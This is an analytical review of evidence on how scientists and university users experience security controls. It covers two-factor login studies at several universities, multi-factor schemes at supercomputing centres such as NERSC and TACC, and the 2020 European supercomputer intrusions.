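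The University of Iowa (2026) warned that research teams may overlook a sponsor's security requirement in an award notice or store sensitive data in the wrong place. It added that security feels like "another administrative hurdle" when staff work out the requirements from scratch for each project. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity for researchers* says that some projects will need Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification in 2026. The US Defense Department uses this scheme to check that contractors protect sensitive information.

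Yang and colleagues also tested respondents' knowledge. Only 13.3 percent claimed a fair understanding of NIST SP 800-171, the standard for protecting CUI, yet nearly everyone correctly answered a true-or-false question about it. Respondents had a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly, so a correct answer does not show that someone could apply the standard in a laboratory.

Judging by their answers, 87.6 percent of respondents also understood FERPA, the US law on student records. Yang and colleagues attributed this to compulsory university training and concluded that researchers can learn compliance rules. But the questions may just have been easy, since 91.5 percent answered correctly on HIPAA, the health privacy law, although far fewer had claimed to know it well.

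The exact percentages may be slightly wrong. The two groups that Yang and colleagues compared add up to 193 people, not 189. Fewer than 6 percent of each group had a good understanding of NIST SP 800-171, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 13.3 percent. Errors of this size do not change the main result, which is that most respondents said they knew little or nothing about CUI.

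### What facilities report about themselves

Between 2016 and 2019, Trusted CI ran three rounds of the NSF Community Cybersecurity Benchmarking Survey, which tracks security at NSF-funded facilities and projects. Respondents answered for their organizations, so the results describe which controls facilities use and not what scientists think of them. Trusted CI's *Annual Report for 2019 / Project Year Four* gives these figures for multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password:

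| Year | Organizations responding | Large facilities among them | Share using multi-factor login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 27 | 9 | 22% |
| 2017 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| 2019 | 23 | 14 | About 75% |

Science Gateways' *2017 Community Survey and NSF Summit Reports Now Available* called the first of these rises "dramatic." But large facilities made up a third of the sample in 2016 and three quarters in 2017. They usually have more money and staff for security than small projects, so part of the rise may reflect who answered. The change in respondents cannot explain the second rise, of about five organizations, because the proportion of large facilities fell between 2017 and 2019.

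The survey covers large facilities fairly well, since 15 of the 25 answered in 2017, but it is less reliable for smaller projects. In 2019, Trusted CI advertised it through its own mailing list and blog, a list for users of NSF-funded supercomputers, and meetings of the large facilities' security staff. Every organization that replied had a security program or was setting one up, which is unlikely to be true of small projects in general. On average, respondents spent 7.5 percent of their technology budgets on security, up from 6.8 percent in 2017.

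In these percentages, a facility counts as using multi-factor login whether every visiting scientist must use it or only a few administrators.

The annual report also shows why support staff's views cannot be taken as scientists' views. In early 2019, security staff from the large facilities reviewed a draft of NSF's guide for facilities, and many had hoped for more prescriptive security guidance. JASON later advised NSF against prescriptive rules. Security staff may want firm rules from a funder partly because they are easier to defend to a reluctant professor.

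### Interviews with six software teams

Interviewers can ask people to explain their answers, which a questionnaire rarely allows. In 2021, a team from Trusted CI interviewed developers of scientific software about how they protect it. The team approached nine projects, and six agreed. The six included the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, the Galaxy Project, which makes software for analyzing scientific data, and Open OnDemand, which gives researchers access to supercomputers through a web browser. The interviews averaged about an hour and a half.

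Adams, Avila and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *The State of the Scientific Software World* that their choice of projects may have biased their interview results. They chose projects that already knew Trusted CI because these were more likely to agree to an interview, and such projects were probably more interested in security than most. Any reluctance the interviewers found may well be stronger in other teams.

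All six teams used two-factor login wherever a service or their institution required it. Few used it where it was optional, even where the interviewers thought it would help, such as for access to a special VPN. One team said it would rather not use two-factor login at all, and that people in its field commonly avoided it where they could.

Some developers also distrusted password managers, programs that store all of a person's passwords in encrypted form. They worried that the company behind the program could see the passwords, or that an intruder could steal them all from one place. Security specialists generally recommend password managers, and an explanation of how the programs work might answer these security concerns, though it would not satisfy someone who objects to the extra time a login takes.

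Money and time came up repeatedly in the interviews, and project leaders often saw security as taking money from science. Sean Peisert, one of the interviewers, later told Berkeley Lab that scientists can see security as "a distraction at best and an impediment at worst." He and his colleagues argued that this view is shortsighted because building security in from the start costs less than adding it later. Their report on the interviews gives no figures to support this claim, and a project leader on a three-year grant may not be there long enough to benefit.

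Most teams said their developers had never had formal security training. Some did not find training useful or could not find a course on the part of security they needed. Commercial courses cost several thousand dollars for a few days, during which the developers would not be writing software. Almost none of the projects had anyone responsible for coordinating security.

The interviewers gave two slightly different accounts of how the teams felt about outside help. In the 2021 report, they wrote that most teams wanted more assistance and a few preferred "going it alone," apparently because nothing bad had happened to them yet. In a later summary, BSSw's *Trusted Cyberinfrastructure Evaluation, Guidance, and Programs for Assurance of Scientific Software*, three of the interviewers wrote that projects tended to reject security support from their own institutions, often because they expected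 no benefit. Both accounts could be true if the teams wanted help from people who understood scientific software and doubted that the campus technology office did. Some teams had tried central services such as vulnerability scanning, with mixed results.

Trusted CI found a similar gap in a 2022 study of the computers that control instruments and machinery at NSF's major facilities. The teams running this equipment often had little contact with security staff. Trusted CI attributed this to the two groups working in different parts of the organization, sometimes in different places, and not fully understanding each other's technical fields, rather than to a lack of interest.

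In *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, Beyer (2025) measured what developers do instead of asking them, using an automated tool to score the security practices of 3,248 research software projects. The average was 3.5 out of 10, even though most of the software had passed peer review. Few projects protected their main code against unreviewed changes or signed their releases so that users could check that a download was genuine. Scoring projects automatically avoids the bias of relying on people who volunteer for interviews, but a low score could come from ignorance, lack of time or a deliberate choice, and the interviews suggest that all three occur.

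Anurag Shankar of Indiana University told EdTech Magazine (2023) that asking researchers to do cybersecurity is "basically dead on arrival" and that trying to teach it to them doesn't work either. His university's SecureMyResearch service instead looks at how researchers already work and gives them step-by-step directions for protecting their data. Its staff talk about getting work done faster and having more time to write grants. Shankar estimated that the service had reached perhaps half of the faculty. This suggests that many researchers will listen to security advice when it comes with help for their work, though it doesn't show whether they change their practices.

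### Newer surveys ask about a wider subject

Since 2024, surveys of academics have tended to ask about research security, which extends well beyond computers to include checks on foreign partners and efforts to keep other governments from exploiting university research. Digital Science, a research technology company, surveyed 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries. Times Higher Education's *Academics' time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024) reported that 45 percent of respondents were spending more time on research security than five years earlier, and that 58 percent expected to spend more in five years' time.

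Those figures measure a growing workload, not how many respondents thought the work was worthwhile. The survey report does identify a "lack of buy-in" among researchers, who may resent rigorous checks, and among administrators with tight budgets. Leslie McIntosh of Digital Science expected universities to fail if they put the responsibility on researchers, who already have too much to do. She wanted researchers to feel supported rather than policed.

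Academics have since objected more directly. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* covered a report in which academics criticized the heightened security measures. Their objection concerns collaboration, which Welch also put at the center of open science. A scientist could share that objection and still not mind entering a code at login, so the criticism is a poor guide to what scientists think of most computer controls.

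These surveys could have reached many more scientists. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment* (2026) draws on answers from 4,003 academic researchers in the United States, about 36 times as many as answered the trustworthy-data survey. Adding a few questions to a survey of that size would fill much of the gap. The questions would cover which controls researchers have to use, how much time they lose to them and how often they get around them. Researchers would probably answer the last question more honestly if the organization running the survey had no power over their accounts or grants.

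## Multi-factor login at universities

Universities record every multi-factor login attempt, so researchers can compare survey answers with behavior. Many universities buy the second step, which follows the password, from Duo, a company owned by Cisco. Users can tap "approve" on a phone notification (a push), answer an automated call, type a code from a text message or an app, or use a small hardware device. Some universities also let users skip the second step on a remembered browser for a set time, often 30 days.

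The second login step is meant to make a stolen password useless on its own. In *Empirical Measurement of Systemic 2FA Usability*, Reynolds, Samarin and colleagues (2020) cite a study of Google accounts that found extra login checks were over 90 percent effective against known attackers. They could not measure how many attacks the second step stopped at the two universities they studied, so their results concern the burden on users.

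### Annoying but easy

Carnegie Mellon University required everyone on its payroll to use Duo by April 2017. *It's not actually that horrible* (Colnago, Devlin and colleagues, 2018) reports two surveys of faculty, staff and students there. The first drew 1,251 responses in the weeks before the deadline, and the second drew 796 three months after it. About 13 percent of the people invited replied each time. Most respondents found Duo annoying but fairly easy to use, and believed it made their accounts safer.

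The title comes from a respondent who had expected Duo to be more trouble than it was worth. The other evidence that people found Duo easier than they had feared is less direct than the before-and-after design suggests, because 90% of the first sample had already activated it and only about 125 people could describe their expectations. These people expected Duo to be harder and more annoying than users found it, but they may have put off enrolling because they already disliked the idea. In the second survey, people who had used Duo for longer rated it very slightly less easy.

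Brigham Young University adopted Duo in June 2017. The following April, Dutson, Allen and colleagues surveyed 4,275 people there for *Don’t punish all of us*. Eighty-six percent found Duo annoying and 69 percent thought it added an inconvenient amount of time, but 56 percent found it easy to use and 55 percent felt more secure with it. Half would have preferred the university not to use it, and 47 percent had been unable to get into their accounts at least once because of it.

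The pattern was similar at the University of Surrey in England, which used Microsoft's system. Tetlay, Treharne and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation*, analyzed responses from 125 students and 101 staff. Many evidently found two-factor login annoying but still worth having, since 57 percent found it annoying and 53 percent would recommend it. Only 23 percent would not recommend it.

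How researchers ask also affects how much opposition they find. At Surrey, 36 percent were unhappy about putting a work app on their own phones. At Carnegie Mellon, about 2 percent of faculty and staff objected to using a personal device, but that figure counts only people who raised the subject unprompted when asked about disadvantages in general. Surrey's staff may also have minded more. The count of three complaints in the 2020 trustworthy-data survey had the same weakness as the Carnegie Mellon figure.

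The most recent results show less opposition. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) studied Duo at the University of California, Irvine, during the 2024–25 academic year. Of 57 survey respondents, 42 were fine with approving a push or found it only somewhat inconvenient, and four wanted the university to remove Duo. People may have grown used to the second step since 2018, when half of Brigham Young's respondents wanted to be rid of it. But the Irvine researchers invited 800 people, nearly all students and most in computing subjects, and offered the answer "I do not like it but understand that it's needed," which gave unhappy users an alternative to asking for Duo's removal.

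### Faculty compared with students and staff

Most people in these studies are students, and none of the studies separates out working scientists, though Dutson and colleagues do report faculty separately. The table shows average agreement at Brigham Young on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last row shows the share who had ever failed to get into their accounts because of Duo.

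| | Students | Faculty | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about account compromise | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Duo is easy to use | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Duo is annoying | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Duo adds too much time | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Would prefer no Duo | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Unable to log in at least once | 49% | 62% | 31% |

Faculty were about as concerned about attacks as staff were, but their opinions of Duo were closer to those of students. Warning them about the danger may therefore do little to change their minds. Their lockouts more likely explain their opinions. Across the whole sample, people who had been locked out rated Duo's ease of use at 2.8, compared with 3.7 for everyone else. Being locked out could lower someone's opinion of Duo, though people who dislike a system may also remember its failures better.

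Faculty and staff opinions do not differ at every university. Colnago and colleagues found that the two groups had similar opinions at Carnegie Mellon, and combined them into one.

Login records from the University of Illinois, however, suggest that faculty had a slightly lighter burden than users overall. The median faculty member went through the second step 82 times in about nine months, compared with 109 times for all users. Reynolds and colleagues found that the median failure rate was 5.2 percent for faculty and 5.8 percent overall. Technical departments, including the sciences and engineering, did about as well as departments such as law and history, so scientific training seems to make little difference.

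The two universities may have differed, but the circumstances of a failed login could also matter. A professor whose phone has no signal in a lecture hall has a worse problem than an administrator who can try again at a desk. One Brigham Young respondent worked in a laboratory with no phone reception and unreliable Wi-Fi, and had to "run down the hall to answer any calls from Duo." The Duo app can generate codes without a connection, but many respondents did not know this.

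Equipment may be another reason. At Illinois, departments paid for faculty members' hardware tokens, which are small devices that display a code. Faculty used them for about 21 percent of their logins, compared with 9 percent for users overall. Codes from these tokens failed 1.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.3 percent for pushes and 7.4 percent for phone calls. Brigham Young's campus store also sold tokens, but when Dutson and colleagues went there to ask, most employees had never heard of them. People who choose a token may be more careful than others, so giving one to every professor might not bring failures down to 1.3 percent, but it would still help anyone who works in places where phones don't work.

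### How much time the second step takes

Respondents at Carnegie Mellon often mentioned the extra time that logging in took. Reynolds and colleagues estimated this extra time using a year of records from the University of California, Berkeley, and about nine months from Illinois, which together held 37.5 million usable events after cleaning. The records did not include how long each second step lasted, so the researchers counted the steps of each type and multiplied each count by a time from earlier experiments, such as 11.8 seconds for a push and 20.8 seconds for a phone call.

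Most users probably spend only about ten minutes a year on the second step of login, according to a paper with data from Illinois and Berkeley. The averages were higher, at 22.7 minutes at Illinois and 15.6 minutes at Berkeley, mainly because a minority of users log in far more than everyone else. About 10 percent of users spent more than an hour a year.

The Berkeley average also appears to contain an error. The paper reports 19,721 hours of push approvals for about 105,000 users, or 11.3 minutes each, but its entry for pushes is 5.5 minutes. Using 11.3 minutes raises Berkeley's average from 15.6 to about 21 minutes.

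Berkeley remembered browsers for 30 days, so its users skipped the second step in 70 percent of logins, while Illinois did not remember browsers. Reynolds and colleagues calculated that Berkeley's users spent about 32 percent less time on the second step, but the corrected difference is only about 6 percent. Berkeley's users had to log in much more often because its web services logged them out after 15 to 30 minutes without activity, while sessions at Illinois lasted 8 to 12 hours. A university that starts remembering browsers but also shortens its sessions may therefore save its users almost no time.

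Prapty and Tsudik measured the time directly in logins to a Linux cluster run by Irvine's computer science school, which is closer to research computing than a payroll website is. After a correct password, users took an average of 7.8 seconds to approve a push, or 9.3 seconds with the slowest 5 percent included. Graduate students were a little slower than undergraduates, at 8.6 seconds.

Multi-factor login can take hours a year for people who log in constantly. One Brigham Young respondent connected to servers all day and had to use Duo "at least 20-30 times a day." At 7.8 seconds each, 20 logins a day over 230 working days take about ten hours a year. The respondent had never noticed the option to be remembered for 30 days. Campus-wide averages are a poor guide to the time spent by such users, who may include many computational scientists.

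### Why a few seconds annoy people

The time a Duo push takes does not seem to explain why people find Duo annoying. Prapty and Tsudik matched survey answers to each person's login records. Those who strongly agreed that Duo was annoying took an average of 7.3 seconds, and those who strongly disagreed took 8.0 seconds. With 57 people, the comparison could miss a modest effect.

Colnago and colleagues found that, of the problems they examined, annoyance was most strongly correlated with how often the phone or token was out of reach when the user needed it (0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Dead batteries, forgotten phones and being unable to open a system were also associated with more annoyance. How often people reported logging in was not significantly related to it. Estimates based on laboratory timings leave out the time spent fetching a phone, so a second step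 that takes eight seconds with the phone on the desk can take much longer in practice.

An interruption can also break a user's train of thought. One Illinois user tried to open a wiki, waited about a minute for a push notification that never came, got an error message on the second attempt and succeeded on the third. By then, the user had forgotten why they wanted to open it.

People sometimes misreport how often they use multi-factor login, but the discrepancy can be smaller than it looks. At Carnegie Mellon, 47 percent of survey respondents said they interacted with Duo a few times a month or less, but 54 percent of users in the logs averaged more than one login attempt a day. Colnago and colleagues suspected that people had underreported. However, about half of the logged attempts came from remembered browsers, which required no action from the user. The survey question was about sending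 a push or typing a code, so many respondents may have answered correctly.

Some of the resentment was misplaced. Twenty people in the first Carnegie Mellon survey complained that Duo could lock them out of their dormitory rooms. The university's housing office said students needed Duo only when installing or reinstalling the phone app that opens the doors. A security office could have answered this complaint with a short notice, but would not have learned of it from its logs alone.

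### When a login fails

Even after users entered the correct password, 6.1 percent of attempts at the second step failed at Illinois and 5.4 percent failed at Berkeley. These rates exclude logins from remembered browsers, which cannot fail, and errors that occurred before the user chose a method. Failures made up 4.4 percent of all 37.5 million events.

Many of these login failures were unfinished attempts rather than mistakes. At Berkeley, the user canceled or abandoned the attempt in nearly half of the failures. At Illinois, the most common cause was an unanswered push or phone call. Wrong codes accounted for a third of failures at Illinois and a sixth at Berkeley.

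Irvine's failure rate was 4.35 percent, and 85 percent of those failures were push notifications that expired before anyone approved them. Another 13 percent involved disabled accounts or people without a working Duo setup, so fewer than 4 percent of attempts failed during ordinary use. Irvine did not remember browsers on this cluster, so its rate is more comparable with the 5.4 and 6.1 percent rates than with the 4.4 percent rate. The lower rate may reflect an improvement since 2018, but computing students at one school are not directly comparable with the populations of two whole universities.

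A few users had most of the login failures. Forty percent of Illinois users had none during the study. At both universities, more than one in seven users failed over 20 percent of the time.

Reynolds and colleagues also measured the time between a failure and the same person's next successful login. Most failures took about a minute to resolve. But for about 40 percent of users the typical gap was hours, and for the worst-affected 20 percent it lasted at least until the next day.

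The long gaps are better evidence that users put off what they were doing than that Duo kept a fifth of them out of their accounts overnight. The logs would look the same for someone who spent the evening trying to reach the help desk and someone who gave up on an unimportant task and went home. About 35 percent of users at Illinois and 20 percent at Berkeley also logged in less than once a month, and one abandoned attempt by such a user could produce a gap of weeks.

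Greenenwald and Patil (2024), in *Just Take It! Exploring 2FA Usability Challenges Through Authentication Log Analysis*, searched about 96 million log entries from Indiana University for repeated failures and found one run of 23 failures. Users often changed their method or device between attempts, apparently trying anything that might work. The analysis came from a ten-week student project that processed the data inconsistently, so it provides little evidence of how common such runs are.

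### The change at Tulsa

In 2022, the University of Tulsa stopped letting users approve a login with a tap in its authenticator app and required them to type in a two-digit number shown on the login screen. This makes it harder to approve a login that somebody else has started, but it is awkward for anyone logging in on the phone itself, who has to switch between the login page and the app.

*Quantifying costs of enhanced security in multifactor authentication* (Hastings, Moore and colleagues, 2025) compares the period from mid-November to the end of May before the change with the same months a year later. People who received codes by text message kept the same procedure, so they can serve as a comparison group.

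| Share of logins that failed | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| App (tap, then two-digit code) | 10.2% | 17.9% | 7.7 points |
| Text message (no change) | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.2 points |

The failure rate also rose by 2.2 percentage points among text-message users in the second year, so something besides the new code was making logins fail more often. Subtracting that from the 7.7-point rise among app users gives an estimate of 5.5 points for the code's effect. App logins were about 17 percent of all attempts at the university, so the extra failures would amount to a little under 1 percent of all attempts.

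The estimate depends on three assumptions:

1. Without the new code, app failures would have risen by the same number of percentage points as text-message failures.
2. Nothing else that changed that year affected one method more than the other.
3. The people using each method stayed much the same, so that, for example, users who struggled with the code did not switch to text messages.

The third assumption is plausible, because each method's share of logins stayed about the same. The first is a bigger problem, because the result depends on whether failures would have risen by the same number of points or in the same proportion. Text-message failures grew by a factor of 1.85, and the same growth would have taken the app's failure rate from 10.2 to 18.8 percent. The actual rate was 17.9 percent, so if failures would have risen in the same proportion, the new code did no harm.

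Hastings and colleagues also followed the same users from week to week and controlled for other influences, including how often people logged in from a phone. In the first year, 10 percent more app logins in a week went with about 1.0 percent more failures, and in the second year with about 1.4 percent more. The corresponding figure for text messages did not change significantly. Once they took the type of device into account, the text-message failure rate hardly rose, so there is little general deterioration to subtract. The code probably caused more failures, but 5.5 points is only a rough estimate of the increase.

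People also spent more time away from university systems after a failed login. Averaged over all logins with each method, including successful ones, this time rose from 35 to 81 minutes for the app and from 10 to 24 minutes for text messages. If successful logins count as zero, dividing by the failure rates gives the average time away per failure, which rose from about 5.7 to 7.6 hours for the app and from about 6.6 to 8.4 hours for text messages. Both groups therefore stayed away nearly two hours longer per failure in the second year, and the code's main effect was to make failures more frequent. Averages this long must include many people who had finished for the day.

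Hastings and colleagues did not know who was faculty, staff or a student, so they used login times as a proxy. They found that people who logged in mostly between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays had the most difficulty with the change. This group probably contained more staff than the others. At Brigham Young, staff had been the most satisfied with Duo, so the group that accepts a control best may not adapt best when the control gets stricter.

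Other universities have made similar changes. According to Indiana University's *About Two-Step Login (Duo) at IU*, students, faculty and staff have had to use Duo's version of the typed code since March 15, 2024, except for retirees and people with an exception. That August, Indiana University (2024) made the codes generated by the Duo app expire after 30 seconds, because attackers had learned that the old codes stayed valid until the user used them or generated a new one. Comparing Indiana's logs before and after these dates would help test whether the Tulsa result holds at a much larger university.

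### Mandates and their scope

Few people adopt a second login step before they have to. At Carnegie Mellon, an announcement in late 2016 had little effect. About three months later, an email from the provost to the whole university caused enrollment among faculty and staff to rise sharply, reaching about 75 percent by the deadline. That figure overstates voluntary acceptance, since they knew the second step would soon be mandatory for them. Most students were free to decline, and only about 20 percent had enrolled by then.

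The University of Surrey first let staff opt in to two-factor login. When enrollment slowed, the university made it compulsory, starting with senior executives. By July 2020, almost all of its 19,500 users were enrolled. Tetlay and colleagues mention exceptions for people without smartphones, some specialist Linux users and certain research areas.

Faculty may be especially unused to being told what to do. In *Double Trouble*, an EDUCAUSE conference talk, staff from Wellesley College discussed introducing two-factor login "at an institution where mandates are uncommon." They found enrolling faculty and administrative staff less straightforward than they had expected.

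Requiring two-factor login seems to cause some resentment. In Carnegie Mellon's second survey, the odds of a higher annoyance rating were 2.4 times as great for people who had to use Duo as for those who had chosen it. The first survey showed no such link, but the researchers had to infer who would be required to use Duo from whether people had used the online personnel system. Colnago and colleagues thought the difference might reflect resentment, a change over time, or unhappy people being more willing to answer the second survey. They still advised universities to make two-factor login compulsory if they could implement it well, because the harm to users' opinions was small.

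Use of two-factor login on other accounts is a harder test of whether a mandate wins people over. In the second survey, 133 people had added it elsewhere after starting to use Duo, and 34 percent of them (about 45) said Duo had influenced the decision. Of the 663 who had not added it, 16 percent (about 106) said Duo had influenced that decision. By these answers, Duo discouraged more than twice as many people as it encouraged, though most respondents reported no influence either way.

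Opinion also depends on what the second step protects. At Carnegie Mellon, 73 percent of respondents thought using Duo was very or extremely important for the personnel system and 67 percent for the VPN, but only 22 percent for video meetings. Brigham Young required Duo only for certain pages, but anyone who had enrolled needed it for every page with a university login. Several students wanted it for their finances but not for their homework.

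Jacob Abbott and Sameer Patil studied two-factor login at Indiana University between 2016 and 2018, as the university moved from making it optional to requiring it for selected systems and then for all of them. According to Reynolds and colleagues, the study combined surveys of 83, 195 and 287 people at different stages with 90 million log entries and 1,600 support calls. Tetlay and colleagues report that the user experience did not suffer while the requirement covered systems with sensitive information, but changed when it covered all systems. Prapty and Tsudik describe the later change as a significant fall in acceptance.

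This is the best campus evidence that scope matters, but more than scope changed in the last stage. People also had to use Duo more often, and the mandate now covered those who had avoided it until then, who were probably the least willing. The surveys were also small for a university of Indiana's size. A fairer test would extend the requirement to all systems for some departments before others and survey the same people each time.

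Limiting the second step to sensitive systems weakens security, because a password stolen from a minor system may also open an important one. Colnago and colleagues suggested starting with the systems that benefit most, though they acknowledged that this could cost more to implement. Reynolds and colleagues proposed that remembering a user's browser could be enough for less sensitive systems, with more frequent checks for the rest. A scientist would then use the second step occasionally for ordinary work and more often for payroll or patient data.

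### Ways around the second step

Universities need a way to let in people who have lost their phones. At Illinois and Berkeley, support staff could issue a temporary code that worked repeatedly for three days. About 5 percent of users ever used one, and about 2 percent did so more than once. Most of them probably had a real problem, but a few at Illinois tried to use temporary codes as their normal way of logging in until they reached the yearly limit, and one user went through 198 codes.

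Account sharing is harder to see in the logs. In Carnegie Mellon's second survey, 51 students, 26 percent of those who answered the question, let someone else into their accounts, often a parent who paid the tuition bill. Sixteen used the separate parent account the university provides for this, and 15 shared their own passwords. Duo made sharing harder, and 20 students now had to coordinate with the other person, for example by passing on a code. Three had registered the other person's device as their own second factor, so every login would have looked normal. The published results on sharing cover only students, so they do not show whether professors share accounts with assistants or lab members.

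Some people weakened a different protection to make Duo work. At Brigham Young University, web filters on Apple devices blocked the Duo login page for some users. A few had the page added to the list of permitted sites, but others turned their filters off.

The few known cases all involve someone who is present to answer a prompt, whereas scientists run unattended scripts on supercomputers.

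## Multi-factor login at supercomputing centers

Scientists usually type commands to a supercomputer over SSH (Secure Shell), an encrypted connection. *Towards Experiment Execution in Support of Community Benchmark Workflows for HPC* (2025) describes SSH as the de facto way to access the machines of the US Department of Energy, NSF and universities. Many connections come from unattended programs, such as one on a laboratory's server that submits new calculations when earlier ones finish.

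A second login step does not affect jobs already in the queue, because they run without another login. It causes difficulty for programs that connect from outside. Scientists have traditionally given such a program an SSH key, which consists of a public file on the supercomputer and a private file on the computer that connects to it. Users can lock the private file with a passphrase, but nobody is there to type it when a script runs at night, so keys for unattended work tend to have none. Anyone who copies the private file of such a key can log in.

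Traditional keys never expire, and a center cannot check whether a user has protected the private key file. If the center requires a one-time code at every login, a stolen key is not enough to log in, but scripts that log in automatically stop working.

### NERSC's expiring keys

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) at Berkeley Lab introduced multi-factor login in stages. NERSC's presentation *Multi-factor Authentication* describes a voluntary phase in which users could opt in and easily opt out, and support for automated work was still to come. In November 2018, Singer told users in *NERSC Multi-Factor Authentication* that it would become compulsory in the new allocation year. They could use a free phone app, a desktop program or a hardware key costing about \$40, and anyone who found none of these workable could ask for an exception. The requirement took effect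 in January 2019, when the center served almost 10,000 scientists, and NERSC (2019) announced it with a profile of a satisfied user.

By then NERSC had built sshproxy, a service that exchanges one multi-factor login for a temporary SSH key:

1. The user runs a small program on their own computer and types their NERSC password followed by a six-digit code from an app.
2. NERSC's server checks both and sends back a new key with a certificate, a signed file that includes the key's expiry date.
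3. Until that date, the user and the user's scripts can connect without typing anything.
4. After that, NERSC asks for the password and a code again.

The key normally lasts 24 hours. A scientist who runs the program at 6 p.m. can leave a script copying files all night, but not all weekend. For longer work, users describe their workflow to NERSC, and staff review the request. According to *SSHProxy* (Singer, 2019), NERSC then creates a "scope," which sets how long the keys last (a week, for example) and who may request them. Those people can get new keys as often as they like until the permission expires, typically after a year.

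These keys are no harder to steal than the old ones, since the private key file is not encrypted, but a thief can use a normal key for at most a day. That is still long enough to do damage, especially since someone logged in to one NERSC machine can move to others without logging in again.

By August 2019, NERSC no longer allowed permanent personal SSH keys. In *Using sshproxy*, Woo-Sun Yang (2019) told users that the only practical difference was having to get a new key once a day, and that people who had never used keys would find connecting easier than before. But anyone whose software could not use SSH keys was "out of luck" and had to enter a password and code.

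NERSC profiled a satisfied user, Shyam Dwaraknath, who worked on the Materials Project, a database of material properties. His group used more than 200 million processor hours a year, but its workflow program ran inside NERSC and submitted jobs from there, so he rarely had to log in to run calculations. He had also known about the multi-factor requirement before he chose his tools. His case shows that heavy automated use is possible with multi-factor login, but it is weak evidence about groups whose programs connect from outside, and NERSC chose the example.

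In *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure* (2019), NERSC staff wrote that other centers had given talks about their deployments without discussing the harder challenges, which were "largely social rather than technical." The voluntary phase and the exceptions are consistent with this, since both gave staff a chance to find users for whom the new login did not work.

By the time of *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), users were accustomed to one prompt a day. NERSC was then testing a system that let Berkeley Lab users log in with their laboratory accounts, but it sometimes asked for codes more often. The project team planned to return to one prompt a day. More than 300 people still chose to sign up in the first six weeks, for the convenience of using an account they already had.

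### Exemptions in Texas

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) initially looked for an additional login step that users would barely notice. In 2013, it announced a trial of Toopher, which used smartphones and GPS. TACC's director, Jay Boisseau, wanted better security "while not imposing barriers to using the systems," according to insideHPC's *TACC to Test Pilot Toopher Authentication Technology* (2013).

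The partnership ended after another company bought Toopher. TACC (2016) said in a presentation on its security practices that it then looked at four commercial suppliers, found them all too expensive, and built its own system from open-source software. Apps and text messages were free to users, and hardware tokens were available for a modest charge. TACC's security staff assumed that about 5 percent of user accounts are usually compromised because of something the user did elsewhere. They also warned that overcomplicated security leads people to do the wrong thing.

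W. Cyrus Proctor and colleagues described the phased rollout, which covered more than 10,000 accounts, in *Securing HPC* (2017). UT Austin's *About TACC Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* lists two services exempt from the second step, Globus and iRODS, which researchers use to move and manage large datasets. Automated programs could use project or community accounts, or scientists could try "reversing your work flow." This presumably meant having a program at TACC connect outward, much as Dwaraknath's did at NERSC, so that nothing outside had to log in.

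Exempting file transfers protects the work that a prompt would disrupt most, but it also lets an attacker reach the data with only one stolen credential. TACC may have since narrowed the exemptions. The list of exemptions dates from the time of XSEDE, an NSF supercomputing program that ended in 2022. TACC's instructions, updated in June 2025, require multi-factor login for "all compute and storage resources."

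### Logins from home institutions

MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs a research system for five universities. It let users log in to the system's web portal through their own institutions instead of issuing them a second set of credentials (Prout, Arcand et al., 2019, *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*). MIT, which had the most users, already required Duo at login. People who leave their institution automatically lose access to the supercomputer, which is otherwise hard to ensure.

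The main obstacle was privacy, because many institutions confirmed that a valid user had logged in but would not disclose which one. About a third of the institutions in the US academic login network automatically released the necessary details to research services. The laboratory had to contact the others one by one, which never took more than a few days.

Prout and colleagues report that 93 percent of active users had enrolled and that they had "received only positive feedback." Both results are weaker evidence about multi-factor login than they sound. The laboratory enrolled every new account by default and left temporary classroom accounts out of the count. It did not strictly require a second factor. SSH users still connected with ordinary keys, which they could now register themselves on the portal. The positive feedback was about a system that no longer made users enter a password,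 and people running automated work had lost nothing in the change.

Other groups have since extended home-institution logins to the command line. Gudu, Hardt and colleagues (2025) worked on a method that leaves the standard SSH software unchanged. At NERSC, sshproxy users can now get their daily key by logging in through their home institution.

### The 2020 break-ins

In May 2020, supercomputing centers across Europe discovered that intruders had been using their scientists' SSH credentials. *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* (Buchmüller, Raffeiner and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack from the perspective of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, where it affected two machines. The intruders logged in as legitimate users, exploited a flaw to gain full control, and searched the system for more passwords and keys.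 They immediately used any private key that had no passphrase.

SSH also keeps a list of the machines a user has connected to, so the intruders could see where to try the stolen keys next. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, called these files "the answer to a villain's prayer" in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026). Experienced users often have accounts on as many supercomputers as they can get, so one stolen key could get intruders into several centers.

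Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cited a journalist's count of at least nine attacked machines in Germany, six of which were offline at the time. The UK's national service, ARCHER, was offline from May 11 to 21. Bath's much smaller machine, with about 400 users, was down for nine days. KIT's two machines came back online in mid-June after a complete reinstallation.

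The attackers' motive is still unclear. Infosecurity Magazine quoted a European security team that attributed two incidents to cryptocurrency mining, but Buchmüller and colleagues reported that most systems contained no mining software. Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage.

ARCHER reset every password and key, and then required both for each login. *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report* (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020) recorded 2,686 support queries in May, up from 330 in April. Of the May queries, 2,476 were self-service requests, which rose because everyone had to set a new password and upload a new key. Technical queries fell from eight to seven. These figures measure the work the reset created but show almost nothing about what users thought of it.

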